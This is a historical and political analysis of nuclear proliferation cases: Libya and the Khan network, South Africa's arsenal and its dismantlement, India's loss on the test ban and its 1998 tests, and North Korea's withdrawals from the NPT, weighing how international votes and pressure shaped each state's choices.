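Libya wanted a bomb before it joined the NPT. Muammar Qaddafi took power in 1969 and began a weapons programme the next year, hoping to gain prestige among Arab states and to match Israel. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of how other states pressed Libya to disarm, records that Libya tried to buy a finished weapon from China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and that all three refused. Qaddafi also gave Pakistan between $100 million and $500 million in return for "full access" to its nuclear programme, but seems to have received only some training for his staff.

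Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 because the Soviet Union would not supply a research reactor otherwise. Its ratification was therefore not evidence that it meant to comply.

Libya had trouble finding nuclear suppliers even as a member of the treaty. The United States, France and China all turned down reactor deals in the 1970s, and American pressure later stopped sales from Argentina and Belgium. These governments suspected, with good reason, that the equipment had a military purpose. A senior Soviet official recalled that when Libya asked Moscow for a more powerful set of plants, both sides understood that they were for military use. Libya was blocked by a series of separate refusals, so it could not have obtained the equipment by winning votes anywhere.

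In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, American aircraft bombed Libya and hit one of Qaddafi's homes. Qaddafi had previously treated nuclear weapons as a matter of Arab prestige, but he now began to describe them as protection. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking a Libya whose missiles could reach New York. The American strike had given him a new reason to want nuclear weapons, as the 1981 air strike on Iraq had given Saddam Hussein.

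### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked on Pakistan's bomb, ran a black-market network that sold nuclear technology to governments, which allowed Libya to bypass the suppliers. In January 1984 he offered Libya enrichment equipment, but a senior Libyan official thought it too demanding for the country's industry, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Libya bought information from the network around 1990 and felt cheated. It returned to the network in 1995, and in the early 2000s agreed to pay $100–200 million for a complete enrichment plant. The network also supplied weapon design documents.

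Businesses in thirteen countries, including Malaysia and Switzerland, made or shipped the network's parts, and few of them needed to know what the final product was. A state that no government would supply could therefore still buy much of what it needed, if it had the money and was willing to overpay.

Libya lacked the ability to use the nuclear technology it bought. Braut-Hegghammer writes that its scientists often did not come to work and that sand clogged the cooling pipes of its Soviet reactor. Expensive laboratory equipment stayed in its boxes because staff feared the unreliable electricity supply would break it. Essential parts of the enrichment machines never arrived. Libya produced no enriched uranium, and the IAEA found no sign of actual work on a weapon.

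Inspectors had been visiting Libya's declared sites since the early 1980s, and throughout that time Libya failed to report uranium imports and experiments. The inspectors learned of these when Libya disclosed them in December 2003. American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network and identified Libya as a customer in about early 2002, roughly twenty years after the concealment began. The lag is about seven years if counted from 1995, when Libya returned to Khan and its programme first became serious enough to worry about.

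### The ship and the renunciation

Libya had hinted for a decade that it might trade the programme away. It sounded out the United States before UN sanctions began in 1992, without success, because Washington then wanted Qaddafi gone. The UN imposed those sanctions in response to the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, which killed 259 people on board. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated the Lockerbie dispute from the dispute over Libya's weapons. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects, and American sanctions would depend on its weapons. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks began the next month.

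In early 2003 Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons. For the next six months Libyan officials continued to deny having a nuclear programme. In early October the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers of enrichment equipment, which the ship's papers listed as used machine parts, and let the ship continue to Libya.

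President Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, kept the seizure secret. Intelligence officers flew to Tripoli and showed the evidence to Libya's intelligence chief. Libya let in a team of experts within two weeks, though it still claimed to want only nuclear power. In November the CIA handed over a recording of Khan discussing the deal with the head of the Libyan programme. When the experts returned in December, the Libyans showed them the uranium and gave up the weapon designs. On 19 December Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons.

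On 10 March 2004 the IAEA Board found Libya non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while commending it for putting things right (IAEA, 2004). Formally, this was the same kind of decision that the Board later took against Iran, but in Libya's case it recorded a settlement that the parties had already reached.

### Why did Qaddafi give up?

The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its programme. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement five days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Libyan experts had already revealed the most secret parts of the programme before the capture. Qaddafi reacted to the news by trying to postpone the announcement, and went ahead only after Blair telephoned to reassure him.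 The talks had also begun before the invasion.

Fear of invasion must have made Qaddafi more willing to make a deal, since he could see what had happened to Saddam Hussein. But fear could also discourage a deal, because he suspected that the United States wanted a confession to justify an attack. After the attacks of September 2001, when the American threat seemed to grow, he placed his largest order with Khan.

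Ray Takeyh, a specialist on the Middle East, credited containment, sanctions and diplomacy. Libya pumped half as much oil in 2003 as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. Sanctions explain why Libya wanted a settlement with Washington better than they explain why it came in 2003, because they had been hurting for years while the nuclear purchases increased. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that Libya also needed a believable promise that it would not suffer anyway if it confessed. The negotiators offered this partly by keeping Israel and the administration's hardliners out of the talks. They also kept quiet about the seized ship, and Saif al-Islam later said this discretion had persuaded his father that Washington and London were acting in good faith.

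The programme Qaddafi traded away was close to worthless by any outside assessment, but he may not have known that. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer reports that Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme both told her they had been about five years from a weapon. Other officials told her that it had not been much of a programme and that Libya had got a good deal. Libyan studies in the 1990s had also raised doubts about how useful a bomb would be, according to Peck, who draws on Braut-Hegghammer's book.

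The seizure of the ship probably best explains the timing. Once the United States and Britain had the equipment and the recording, Libya could no longer hope to hide the programme and had to either confess or be exposed. The negotiators had taken care to make confession look safer, and sanctions made the reward for it worth having. The effect of the Iraq war is harder to judge, because we can't know what Libya would have done without it.

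### What 2011 did to later promises

Cirincione and Prasad (2004), in *One Year Later in Libya*, called Libya's disarmament a model for ending a weapons programme by changing a regime's behaviour without replacing the regime. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But many of the Libyan officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated, because the economic benefits had been small and other governments still treated them as inferiors.

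Libya had also failed to get the security guarantee it wanted from the United States, though Britain signed a letter in 2006 in which each country promised not to use force against the other. Saif al-Islam said that one of his father's greatest worries was that, without the programme, Western governments might one day back a popular uprising against him. They did so in 2011, when American, British and other aircraft intervened in Libya's civil war. Rebels captured and killed Qaddafi that October.

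American officials do not seem to have weighed how attacking Libya would affect the next such bargain. By participants' accounts, the senior advisers in the White House meetings argued about a threatened massacre and did not raise the 2003 deal. A few junior staff warned that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* reports that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, responded by telling an audience that his country would not follow Libya's path, and that North Korea called the 2003 deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". Both governments had reasons to say this whether or not they believed it, and both had nuclear programmes long before 2011. Qaddafi's programme probably would not have given him a weapon by then, so he may have lost less protection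 than they suggested. But a government deciding whether to confess has to judge how it will be treated several years later, by leaders who did not make the original promise. After 2011, an American negotiator offering such a promise had to explain why it would last longer than the one to Libya, which had held for less than eight years.

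## Did exclusion and lost votes push South Africa and India toward the bomb?

Iraq and Libya hid their work because they had promised not to do it, whereas South Africa and India built their weapons outside the NPT and had made no such promise. Both South Africa and India suffered public defeats, however. IAEA members took away South Africa's Board seat in 1977 and turned away its delegates in 1979. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a nuclear test ban over India's opposition. Both governments resented these decisions and later cited them, but each had begun work on nuclear explosives years earlier.

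| Date | Exclusion and pressure on South Africa | South African programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1971 | General hostility to apartheid | Decision to enrich uranium; secret research on explosives |
| 1974 | No nuclear penalties yet | Prime minister approves a device and a test site |
| 1975–1976 | United States stops supplying reactor fuel | First test shaft finished |
| 1977 | Loss of IAEA Board seat; discovery of the test site; UN arms embargo | First device finished, without bomb-grade uranium |
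| 1978 | US law blocks further nuclear exports | First highly enriched uranium; deterrent strategy approved |
| 1979 | IAEA General Conference rejects its credentials | First device with a uranium core |
| 1982–1989 | Wider sanctions | Deliverable weapons built |
| 1990–1993 | Sanctions ease | Dismantlement, NPT accession, disclosure |

### Explosives research before the exclusions

South Africa mined uranium, and many of its nuclear scientists had trained in the United States and Europe. In the 1960s they began enrichment experiments in a small warehouse in central Pretoria, and in early 1969 the government decided to build a pilot plant, the Y-Plant. The same year, the state's Atomic Energy Board set up a committee to study using nuclear explosions in mining, an idea the United States was then promoting. The minister of mines approved secret research on a nuclear explosive device in 1971.

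*South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (ISIS, 1994), by the physicist David Albright, reports that a small team tested a scale model of a gun-type device at a propellants laboratory in May 1974. This type of device fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to start the explosion. The test convinced the board that a device was feasible, and Prime Minister John Vorster approved its development that year, along with an underground test site. Nobody had yet cut off South Africa's nuclear supplies or removed it from an IAEA body, but its foreign relations were already poor. The Security Council had called for a voluntary arms embargo against it in 1963.

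South African officials disagree about when the explosives became weapons. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state nuclear corporation, dates the change to about 1977. F. W. de Klerk, the president who later disclosed the programme, said the government had decided on a deterrent as early as 1974. Barletta and Ellington (1999) note in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the IAEA officials who investigated the programme also settled on 1974, and that an American intelligence report put the start in 1973.

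The date when the programme became military matters because Stumpf thinks American fuel denial probably pushed South Africa into building a full arsenal. If the aim was already military in 1974, the denial came too late to have caused it. Stumpf also had a reason to prefer a later date, because it makes his agency look like a civilian body that foreign pressure pushed into weapons work. His account is supported by the fact that no aircraft could have delivered the early devices. But the team had worked under tight security since 1972. Stumpf attributes this mainly to the sensitivity of the enrichment project, although the government had publicly announced that project in 1970.

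### Fuel denial and the Kalahari test site

The United States had supplied South Africa's Safari-1 research reactor and its fuel, and IAEA inspectors monitored the reactor. In 1975 or 1976 (accounts differ), the United States stopped supplying fuel, but it kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to the IAEA. The law also applied to existing contracts, including one to fuel two power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town. The US government refused to release uranium it had already enriched for Koeberg but still charged for the enrichment. South Africa eventually sold the uranium and put its loss at about $30 million.

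Fuel denial gave South Africa a civilian reason to enrich more uranium. The Y-Plant, which made the bomb material, also began to make fuel for Safari-1, and the government built a larger plant for Koeberg. Pabian (1995), who followed the programme for more than twenty years as a US government analyst, observes in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* that direct American involvement, and any leverage that came with it, had also largely ended by 1976.

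Export controls slowed some of the work. Armscor, the state arms company, had trouble getting spare parts for equipment it had bought in breach of sanctions, so it preferred to make its own. But a gun-type bomb is fairly simple, and few of the imported machines Albright saw at the weapons plant were on any international control list. Stumpf puts the cost of the whole programme at about $200 million, a small fraction of what Iraq reportedly spent.

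On 30 July 1977 a Soviet satellite found the test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow alerted Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to test. France, which was building the Koeberg reactors, warned of "grave consequences". South African officials say they had planned only a "cold" test without bomb-grade uranium. This is plausible because the Y-Plant produced no such uranium until January 1978.

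The government abandoned the site that August but continued the programme. In 1979 it put Armscor in charge of building the weapons, and Armscor placed its factory inside a vehicle-testing ground, at a turning marked only "Workshop". Foreign governments had discovered the programme three years after Vorster approved it, much sooner than they discovered Iraq's or Libya's. Their pressure stopped the test, which satellites could detect, but the enrichment plant kept running.

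### Two defeats at the IAEA

In 1977 Egypt replaced South Africa in the IAEA Board seat reserved for the most advanced nuclear country in Africa. In December 1979 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegates and urged the country to join the NPT and accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. The conference met in New Delhi, and South African officials pointed out that India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 without a similar penalty. The United States voted against the exclusion because it thought IAEA membership was the only remaining way to influence South Africa from outside.

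These votes did not bar South Africa from any technology it had been free to pursue. It was outside the NPT, so it could lawfully build a bomb before and after both votes. The credentials vote also came too late to explain the arsenal. Vorster had approved a deterrent strategy in April 1978, and in July 1979 an official committee had recommended building seven weapons.

The IAEA votes may have done more to keep South Africa out of the NPT than to push it toward the bomb. Stumpf writes that the votes helped convince the government that joining would be worthless without fundamental political reform at home, because other states would still treat the country as an outcast.

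Pabian goes further and argues that humiliation made the South African government more determined and more secretive. He compares South Africa after the Kalahari discovery with Iraq after Israel bombed its reactor. The comparison fits the move to Armscor, but his evidence is mainly the order of events. Cuban troops were arriving in Angola in the same years, which could also explain the government's behaviour.

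The threat of another vote led South Africa to bargain. In the late 1980s, shortly before a General Conference session that was due to debate its expulsion, the country usually announced it was willing to discuss joining the NPT. Members deferred its suspension each time. Meanwhile, Armscor finished its first fully qualified weapon in August 1987 and then built more.

### Angola and the scientists

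South Africa lost a friendly power in the region when Portugal gave up its colonies of Angola and Mozambique in 1975. South Africa intervened in Angola's civil war that year with covert American support, but Washington dissociated itself once the operation became public. Cuba sent troops to support the other side and eventually had 50,000 in Angola. South Africa's leaders concluded that nobody would help them if the Soviet Union and its allies attacked.

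They designed their nuclear strategy to force Western governments to help, in three phases:

1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If its territory came under threat, it would reveal them privately to the United States and perhaps others.
3. If no help came, it would announce them publicly or set one off underground.

The South African government never went beyond the first phase, though it came close to preparing for the third. In 1988, while a ceasefire in Angola was still fragile, Armscor built a shed over one of the Kalahari shafts and checked that the shaft was usable.

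The strategy makes sense only for a state without a dependable ally, so it supports the view that isolation shaped the arsenal. That isolation was mainly military, and losing a seat on the IAEA board in Vienna did little to worsen it. In a secret memorandum in May 1981, South Africa told Washington that signing the NPT would "set the minds of its would-be attackers at rest". The memorandum also said that its nuclear programmes were peaceful, although South Africa had assembled a device with a uranium core eighteen months earlier.

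*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) draws on dozens of interviews with South African policymakers and finds only partial support for the view that a security threat drove the programme. The timing of the main decisions fits this view, but the threat was remote and nuclear weapons were of limited use against it. Officials were also confused about what the weapons were for, which is odd if they built them to meet a particular threat. Secrecy gave the nuclear scientists extra influence, although politicians made the decisive choices.

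Cuban troops arrived in Angola too late to explain Vorster's approval of the programme in 1974. Scientific ambition better explains the early work, and people in the programme described a "can-do" mentality to Albright. But the war there better explains why the government later paid for weapons that aircraft could carry.

Both explanations depend heavily on the word of people who took part in the programme. Officials destroyed the last policy documents on 24 March 1993, the day de Klerk disclosed it. The surviving participants said they had never meant to use the bombs in war. Roger Jardine of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, disagreed and saw the weapons as a guarantee for apartheid itself.

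### Dismantlement and inspection

In December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa agreed that Cuban troops would leave Angola and that Namibia, which South Africa controlled, would become independent. De Klerk took office in September 1989 and told his senior advisers that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the bomb. Stumpf blames isolation for the arsenal, but under de Klerk it also became a reason to give the weapons up, because he was prepared to reform the country and so could expect other states to readmit it. Pabian suspects that de Klerk's government also worried about who would inherit the weapons, although it never said so.

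South Africa dismantled its six completed bombs one at a time from July 1990, so it kept some deterrent until the last was dismantled. It joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September, but kept the former arsenal secret. The treaty did not require it to reveal weapons it no longer had. According to van Wyk and van Wyk (2024), the ANC had made resistance to the secret programme a pillar of its global campaign against apartheid. In late 1992 the ANC alleged that the government might be hiding bomb-grade uranium, and de Klerk referred to such allegations when he disclosed the programme.

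IAEA inspectors had already suspected a weapons programme because South Africa had declared a large stock of bomb-grade metal. It was harder to establish that the declared stock was complete. To check, they compared the uranium that had gone into the Y-Plant over its lifetime with everything that had come out. The waste in more than 270 cylinders contained more uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, than the bomb-grade stock did, and nobody had measured it precisely. A small error in estimating the uranium-235 in the waste could therefore make bomb material seem to be missing, or hide a real shortfall.

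In September 1992 the inspectors reported an apparent discrepancy between the declared amount and what the plant could have made. A year later the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the two matched. Reaching this cautious conclusion took about two years, even though South Africa had invited inspectors to go almost anywhere. The inspectors learned from Western intelligence about one undeclared building where scientists had tested a bomb core.

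### How India lost its veto on the test ban

India called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, and in 1993 it co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution that led to talks on a ban. The talks were held at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Early in 1996 India proposed tying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, as the Acronym Institute reported at the time. The nuclear powers refused. India objected that they had already carried out about two thousand tests and could keep improving their weapons in laboratories, while a country that had tested once would have to stop. In June it added that signing would harm its national security.

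The Geneva test-ban negotiations ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. India rejected the text and blocked the conference from forwarding it to the UN. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote. The Assembly had prepared for this in December 1995 by declaring itself ready to reconvene to endorse a test ban. Even Pakistan, India's main rival, had said it would regret any attempt to bypass the Geneva conference, according to a newspaper report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education (1996).

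The UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) records that the Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it.

The vote did not bind India, because a treaty binds only states that sign and ratify it. The Indian government was angrier about Article XIV, which sets out when the treaty enters into force. The text in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors, including India. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on including India because they did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. An earlier version of the list consisted of states that would host monitoring stations, and India had tried to stay off it by withdrawing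 its offer to host any.

India's representative told the Assembly that treaties come from voluntary agreement and not from "procedural manoeuvre and political persuasion", according to a press release from the UN General Assembly (1996). Under the clause, the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, so India legally regained a power it had just lost in Geneva. But the treaty provided for a conference if it had not taken effect three years after opening for signature. Indian officials expected the members to use that meeting, due in September 1999, to press India to join.

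The treaty is still not in force thirty years later. India is only one of the obstacles, since the United States, China and several others on the list have not ratified it either.

### From the vote to the 1998 tests

India's preparations to test began before the vote. The NPT's indefinite extension in May 1995 had made India's exclusion from the recognised nuclear powers permanent. In December American satellites detected activity at Pokhran, the desert site of the 1974 test. The US ambassador showed Indian officials a photograph, and Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao held off. He never publicly explained his intentions, but the timing suggests he wanted to test before a ban brought heavier consequences for testing, much as a state in the model may start a programme as insurance before a vote.

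The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted India to have nuclear weapons, took office in May 1996. According to George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee authorised tests but put the order on hold until he could win a confidence vote. The BJP was the largest party in parliament but had no majority, and he resigned after thirteen days because he could not find enough support to win the vote. These events came almost four months before the defeat in New York.

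The two governments that followed did not test, even after India's defeat. The BJP returned to power on 19 March 1998 and tested on 11 and 13 May, less than eight weeks later. Engineers had learned from the 1995 episode what satellites could see, so they worked largely at night, and American intelligence missed the preparations.

Perkovich gives most weight to domestic causes. He describes scientists eager to prove their designs and politicians who saw the bomb as a mark of national greatness, and he argues that no new threat required a test in 1998. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly, in *India's Pathway to Pokhran II* (1999), gives more weight to China, Pakistan and the lack of a great power willing to guarantee India's security. In a letter to President Clinton after the first tests, Vajpayee justified them by citing the threat from China and its help to Pakistan.

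Threats from abroad explain why India wanted the option to build a bomb better than they explain when it held the tests. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, and Pakistan had been able to build one since about the late 1980s. Pakistan tested a new missile on 6 April 1998, but the BJP had already promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option" to acquire nuclear weapons. Since the BJP had also ordered tests in 1996, the change of government best explains the timing.

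The test ban negotiations probably mattered too, because they set a deadline. The deadline helps explain why Rao, who led a party much more cautious about the bomb, came close to testing. Vajpayee's behaviour after the tests also fits this view. He announced a moratorium as soon as they were over, and in September 1998 he told the General Assembly that India did not want to delay the treaty's entry into force beyond the following September. With its test data in hand, his government could be more flexible, although India never signed. The lost vote is harder to connect to the tests, because India had prepared to test before the vote and then waited twenty months after it.

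India neither broke nor left a treaty when it tested in 1998. It had never joined the NPT, and the 1963 test ban, which it had joined, allows underground explosions. Pakistan, also outside the NPT, answered with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. The Security Council unanimously condemned both countries in June, and the United States imposed sanctions, most of which it had lifted by the end of 2001. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to let India buy reactors and fuel for its civilian programme, although India had kept its weapons and still refused to join the NPT.

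## Why did North Korea leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

North Korea belonged to the NPT, unlike South Africa and India when they built their weapons. It announced its withdrawal twice, in 1993 and 2003, each time within days or weeks of an IAEA decision against it. The timing makes this look like the clearest case of a state leaving because it was outvoted, although North Korea's nuclear programme was much older than those decisions and the country stayed in the treaty after some of its worst defeats.

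### A reluctant member

North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) began building a small reactor at its Yongbyon nuclear centre in 1979. Around 1987 it started work there on a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). It had joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) cites reports that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. The Soviet Union never supplied them, so North Korea took on the treaty's obligations without the benefit it had joined for.

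New members of the treaty have eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years, until 10 April 1992. The state news agency, KCNA (2003), later blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea and on Team Spirit, a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. The United States announced in September 1991 that it was withdrawing its short-range nuclear weapons, and the two countries called off the exercise in January 1992. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement at the end of that month.

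Russia also put pressure on North Korea by threatening to stop supplying oil and arms. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) quotes a judgement that Kim Il Sung, the country's leader, wanted to sell compliance "at as high a price as possible".

### How inspectors found the missing plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea declared the reactor, the separation plant and two much larger reactors under construction. Fischer writes that one of these could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single operation in 1990.

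The inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. Separating plutonium from used fuel also removes an element called americium, which then builds up again as some of the plutonium decays. The amount of americium therefore shows how long ago the separation took place. According to Peh and Park, the samples indicated three separations between 1989 and 1991.

The waste did not match the plutonium either. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to two gloves from different pairs, meaning that other waste and other plutonium had to exist somewhere (IAEA (1993)). He said the analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Peh and Park cite an estimate by IAEA officials of 7 to 14 kilograms, enough for at least one bomb.

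Separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. At one, landscaping now hid the lower floor of a building. At the other, workers had covered the site with earth and planted trees. Inspectors briefly visited the building in September 1992 and saw only one storey, with military equipment inside. North Korea then refused to let them take samples, saying both sites were military.

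Detection came about three years after North Korea first separated plutonium without declaring it, compared with nearly ten years for Iraq and about twenty for Libya. Blix credited stronger inspection techniques and more information from member states.

### The first withdrawal

On 9 February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection of the two sites. The IAEA had never before demanded one at a site that a state had not declared. On 25 February the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT.

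The Board had adopted the February resolution without a vote, as the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) confirms. It repeated the demand on 18 March, again without a vote. Its members first divided on 1 April, when the Board found North Korea non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council. *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993) reports that China and Libya voted against and that India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained, so at most 29 of the 35 members voted in favour. North Korea had therefore lost a formal decision before it gave notice of withdrawal, but the Board did not find it non-compliant until twenty days after the notice.

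The government expected that condemnation. In its statement of 12 March, which the IAEA reprinted, it predicted that if it refused the inspection, the United States would take the matter to the Security Council and seek "collective sanctions". Its safeguards agreement would lapse once it left the NPT, so leaving would have removed the basis for later findings. The government may have given notice of withdrawal as much because of the vote it expected next as because of the previous one.

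On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The Independent reported that the sponsors had worded the resolution to avoid a Chinese veto and left out any mention of sanctions. The United States then opened direct talks. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it for "as long as it considers it necessary", according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

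### Leaving the IAEA and making a deal

North Korea now claimed a "unique status", half in and half out of the treaty. It let inspectors service their cameras and seals but not carry out full inspections. In November the UN General Assembly voted 140 to 1, with nine abstentions, to urge it to cooperate, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. North Korea cast the only vote against. Its ambassador reacted angrily, but the government did not resume its withdrawal.

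In May 1994 operators unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium earlier fuel had produced. On 10 June the IAEA Board concluded that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" and suspended all non-medical technical aid. Three days later North Korea left the agency.

North Korea's withdrawal from the IAEA is the best evidence that a Board decision made it leave any treaty or organisation, and KCNA gives the resolution as the reason. But North Korea lost little by leaving the agency. The Board had just taken away most of the practical benefit of membership, and in the IAEA's view the safeguards agreement remained in force because North Korea was still in the NPT.

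The United States proposed UN sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, the capital, and met Kim Il Sung, who died soon afterwards. Further talks produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994:

- North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants, eventually dismantle them, and stay in the NPT.
- The United States would arrange for two modern power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.
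- North Korea would open the suspected waste sites only when the reactor project was well advanced, which Fischer put at five years or more.

American critics objected that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have started. Fischer observes that none of them offered a credible alternative.

### The second withdrawal

The reactors were due in 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. That October the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium, which would have been a second route to a bomb. The officials later denied having admitted it. In November the consortium building the reactors decided to stop the oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment.

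On 29 November the IAEA Board called on North Korea to explain the reports, again without a vote. The foreign minister rejected the resolution in a letter, and ten days later the government ended the freeze, giving the loss of the oil as its reason. It began cutting the IAEA's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. The Board called for their return on 6 January 2003. On 10 January North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

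| Date | Decision | Result | North Korea's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 1993 | IAEA Board demands access to two sites | No vote taken | Gives notice of leaving the NPT 15 days later |
| 1 April 1993 | Board finds non-compliance | 2 against, 4 abstentions | Offers talks but still refuses the special inspection |
| 11 May 1993 | Security Council calls for compliance | 13–0, 2 abstentions | Suspends its withdrawal a month later |
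| November 1993 | General Assembly urges cooperation | 140–1, 9 abstentions | Stays in the NPT |
| 10 June 1994 | Board cuts technical aid | Adopted | Leaves the IAEA 3 days later |
| 29 November 2002 | Board seeks an explanation of enrichment reports | No vote taken | Rejects the resolution; later ends the freeze over oil |
| 6 January 2003 | Board calls for inspectors to return | Unanimous | Announces its exit 4 days later |
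| 12 February 2003 | Board reports North Korea to the Security Council | 31–0, 2 abstentions | Says it has already left |

### Did the votes drive it out?

Three of these decisions came shortly before a departure or a notice of one, which is hard to explain by chance. But after the condemnations of April and May 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and the most lopsided defeat, in the General Assembly, changed nothing. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors and announced that it would restart its reactor before the resolution of 6 January 2003, so the resolution may explain why it left the treaty that week but does not explain why it went back to making plutonium.

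The votes coincided with other events. The allies resumed the Team Spirit military exercise in March 1993, and North Korea declared a "state of semi-war" three days before its notice of withdrawal. In 2002 President Bush named North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and by that winter the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, which he had also named.

The discovery of undeclared nuclear work explains the timing of North Korea's withdrawals better than the votes do. Ford points out in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea announced each withdrawal after others had confronted it over such work, on plutonium the first time and on uranium the second. Membership had been easy while nobody inspected, but after 1992 North Korea had to either open its waste sites, which would reveal how much plutonium it had, or face repeated condemnation. Laboratory analysis and intelligence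 exposed the work before the Board acted. The Board then added a formal demand that was harder to evade and a legal finding that the Security Council could use.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 because the United States had begun to negotiate. The mismatch was already widely known by then, so its discovery cannot fully explain North Korea's actions. Peh and Park conclude that North Korea gave notice to create a crisis that would bring Washington back to direct talks. If so, the notice succeeded, and the Agreed Framework then gave North Korea a new reason to stay in the treaty and let it keep the waste sites closed to inspectors for years.

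The withdrawal of 2003 began in a similar way. North Korea offered to let the United States verify separately that it was making no weapons, and said it might reverse its decision if the oil deliveries resumed, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Losyukov, visited Pyongyang that January. In an interview afterwards, included in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003), he said that the North Koreans would accept inspectors under certain conditions and wanted American security guarantees in return, but that Washington refused to settle the matter that way. Losyukov also insisted that North Korea had no nuclear weapons programme, so he was not a reliable judge of its intentions.

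*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (Du Preez and Potter, 2003) raises another possibility, that the new leader, Kim Jong Il, had decided he needed a bomb to deter an American attack. Restarting the reactor fits both explanations, since it raised the pressure on Washington and produced plutonium. In September 2005, in talks with five other governments, North Korea agreed in principle to give up its weapons and return to the NPT, but it tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

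The nuclear test proves that North Korea went on to build a bomb, but not that it had ruled out a deal in January 2003. A threat to leave that fails to win concessions looks much like a firm decision to leave, because the state ends up outside the treaty either way. Most likely, the discovery of secret nuclear work started both crises, and North Korea used the first withdrawal mainly to bargain. By 2003 it was probably willing to leave if bargaining failed.

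### What the government said

In both withdrawal statements, North Korea put the American military threat first and the IAEA second. In 1993 it complained of "nuclear war" exercises and of agency officials who relied on American intelligence. It also argued that if it opened one military site, the United States would demand another the next day. Coe and Vaynman argue that such fear can make a state resist inspection whether or not it is cheating.

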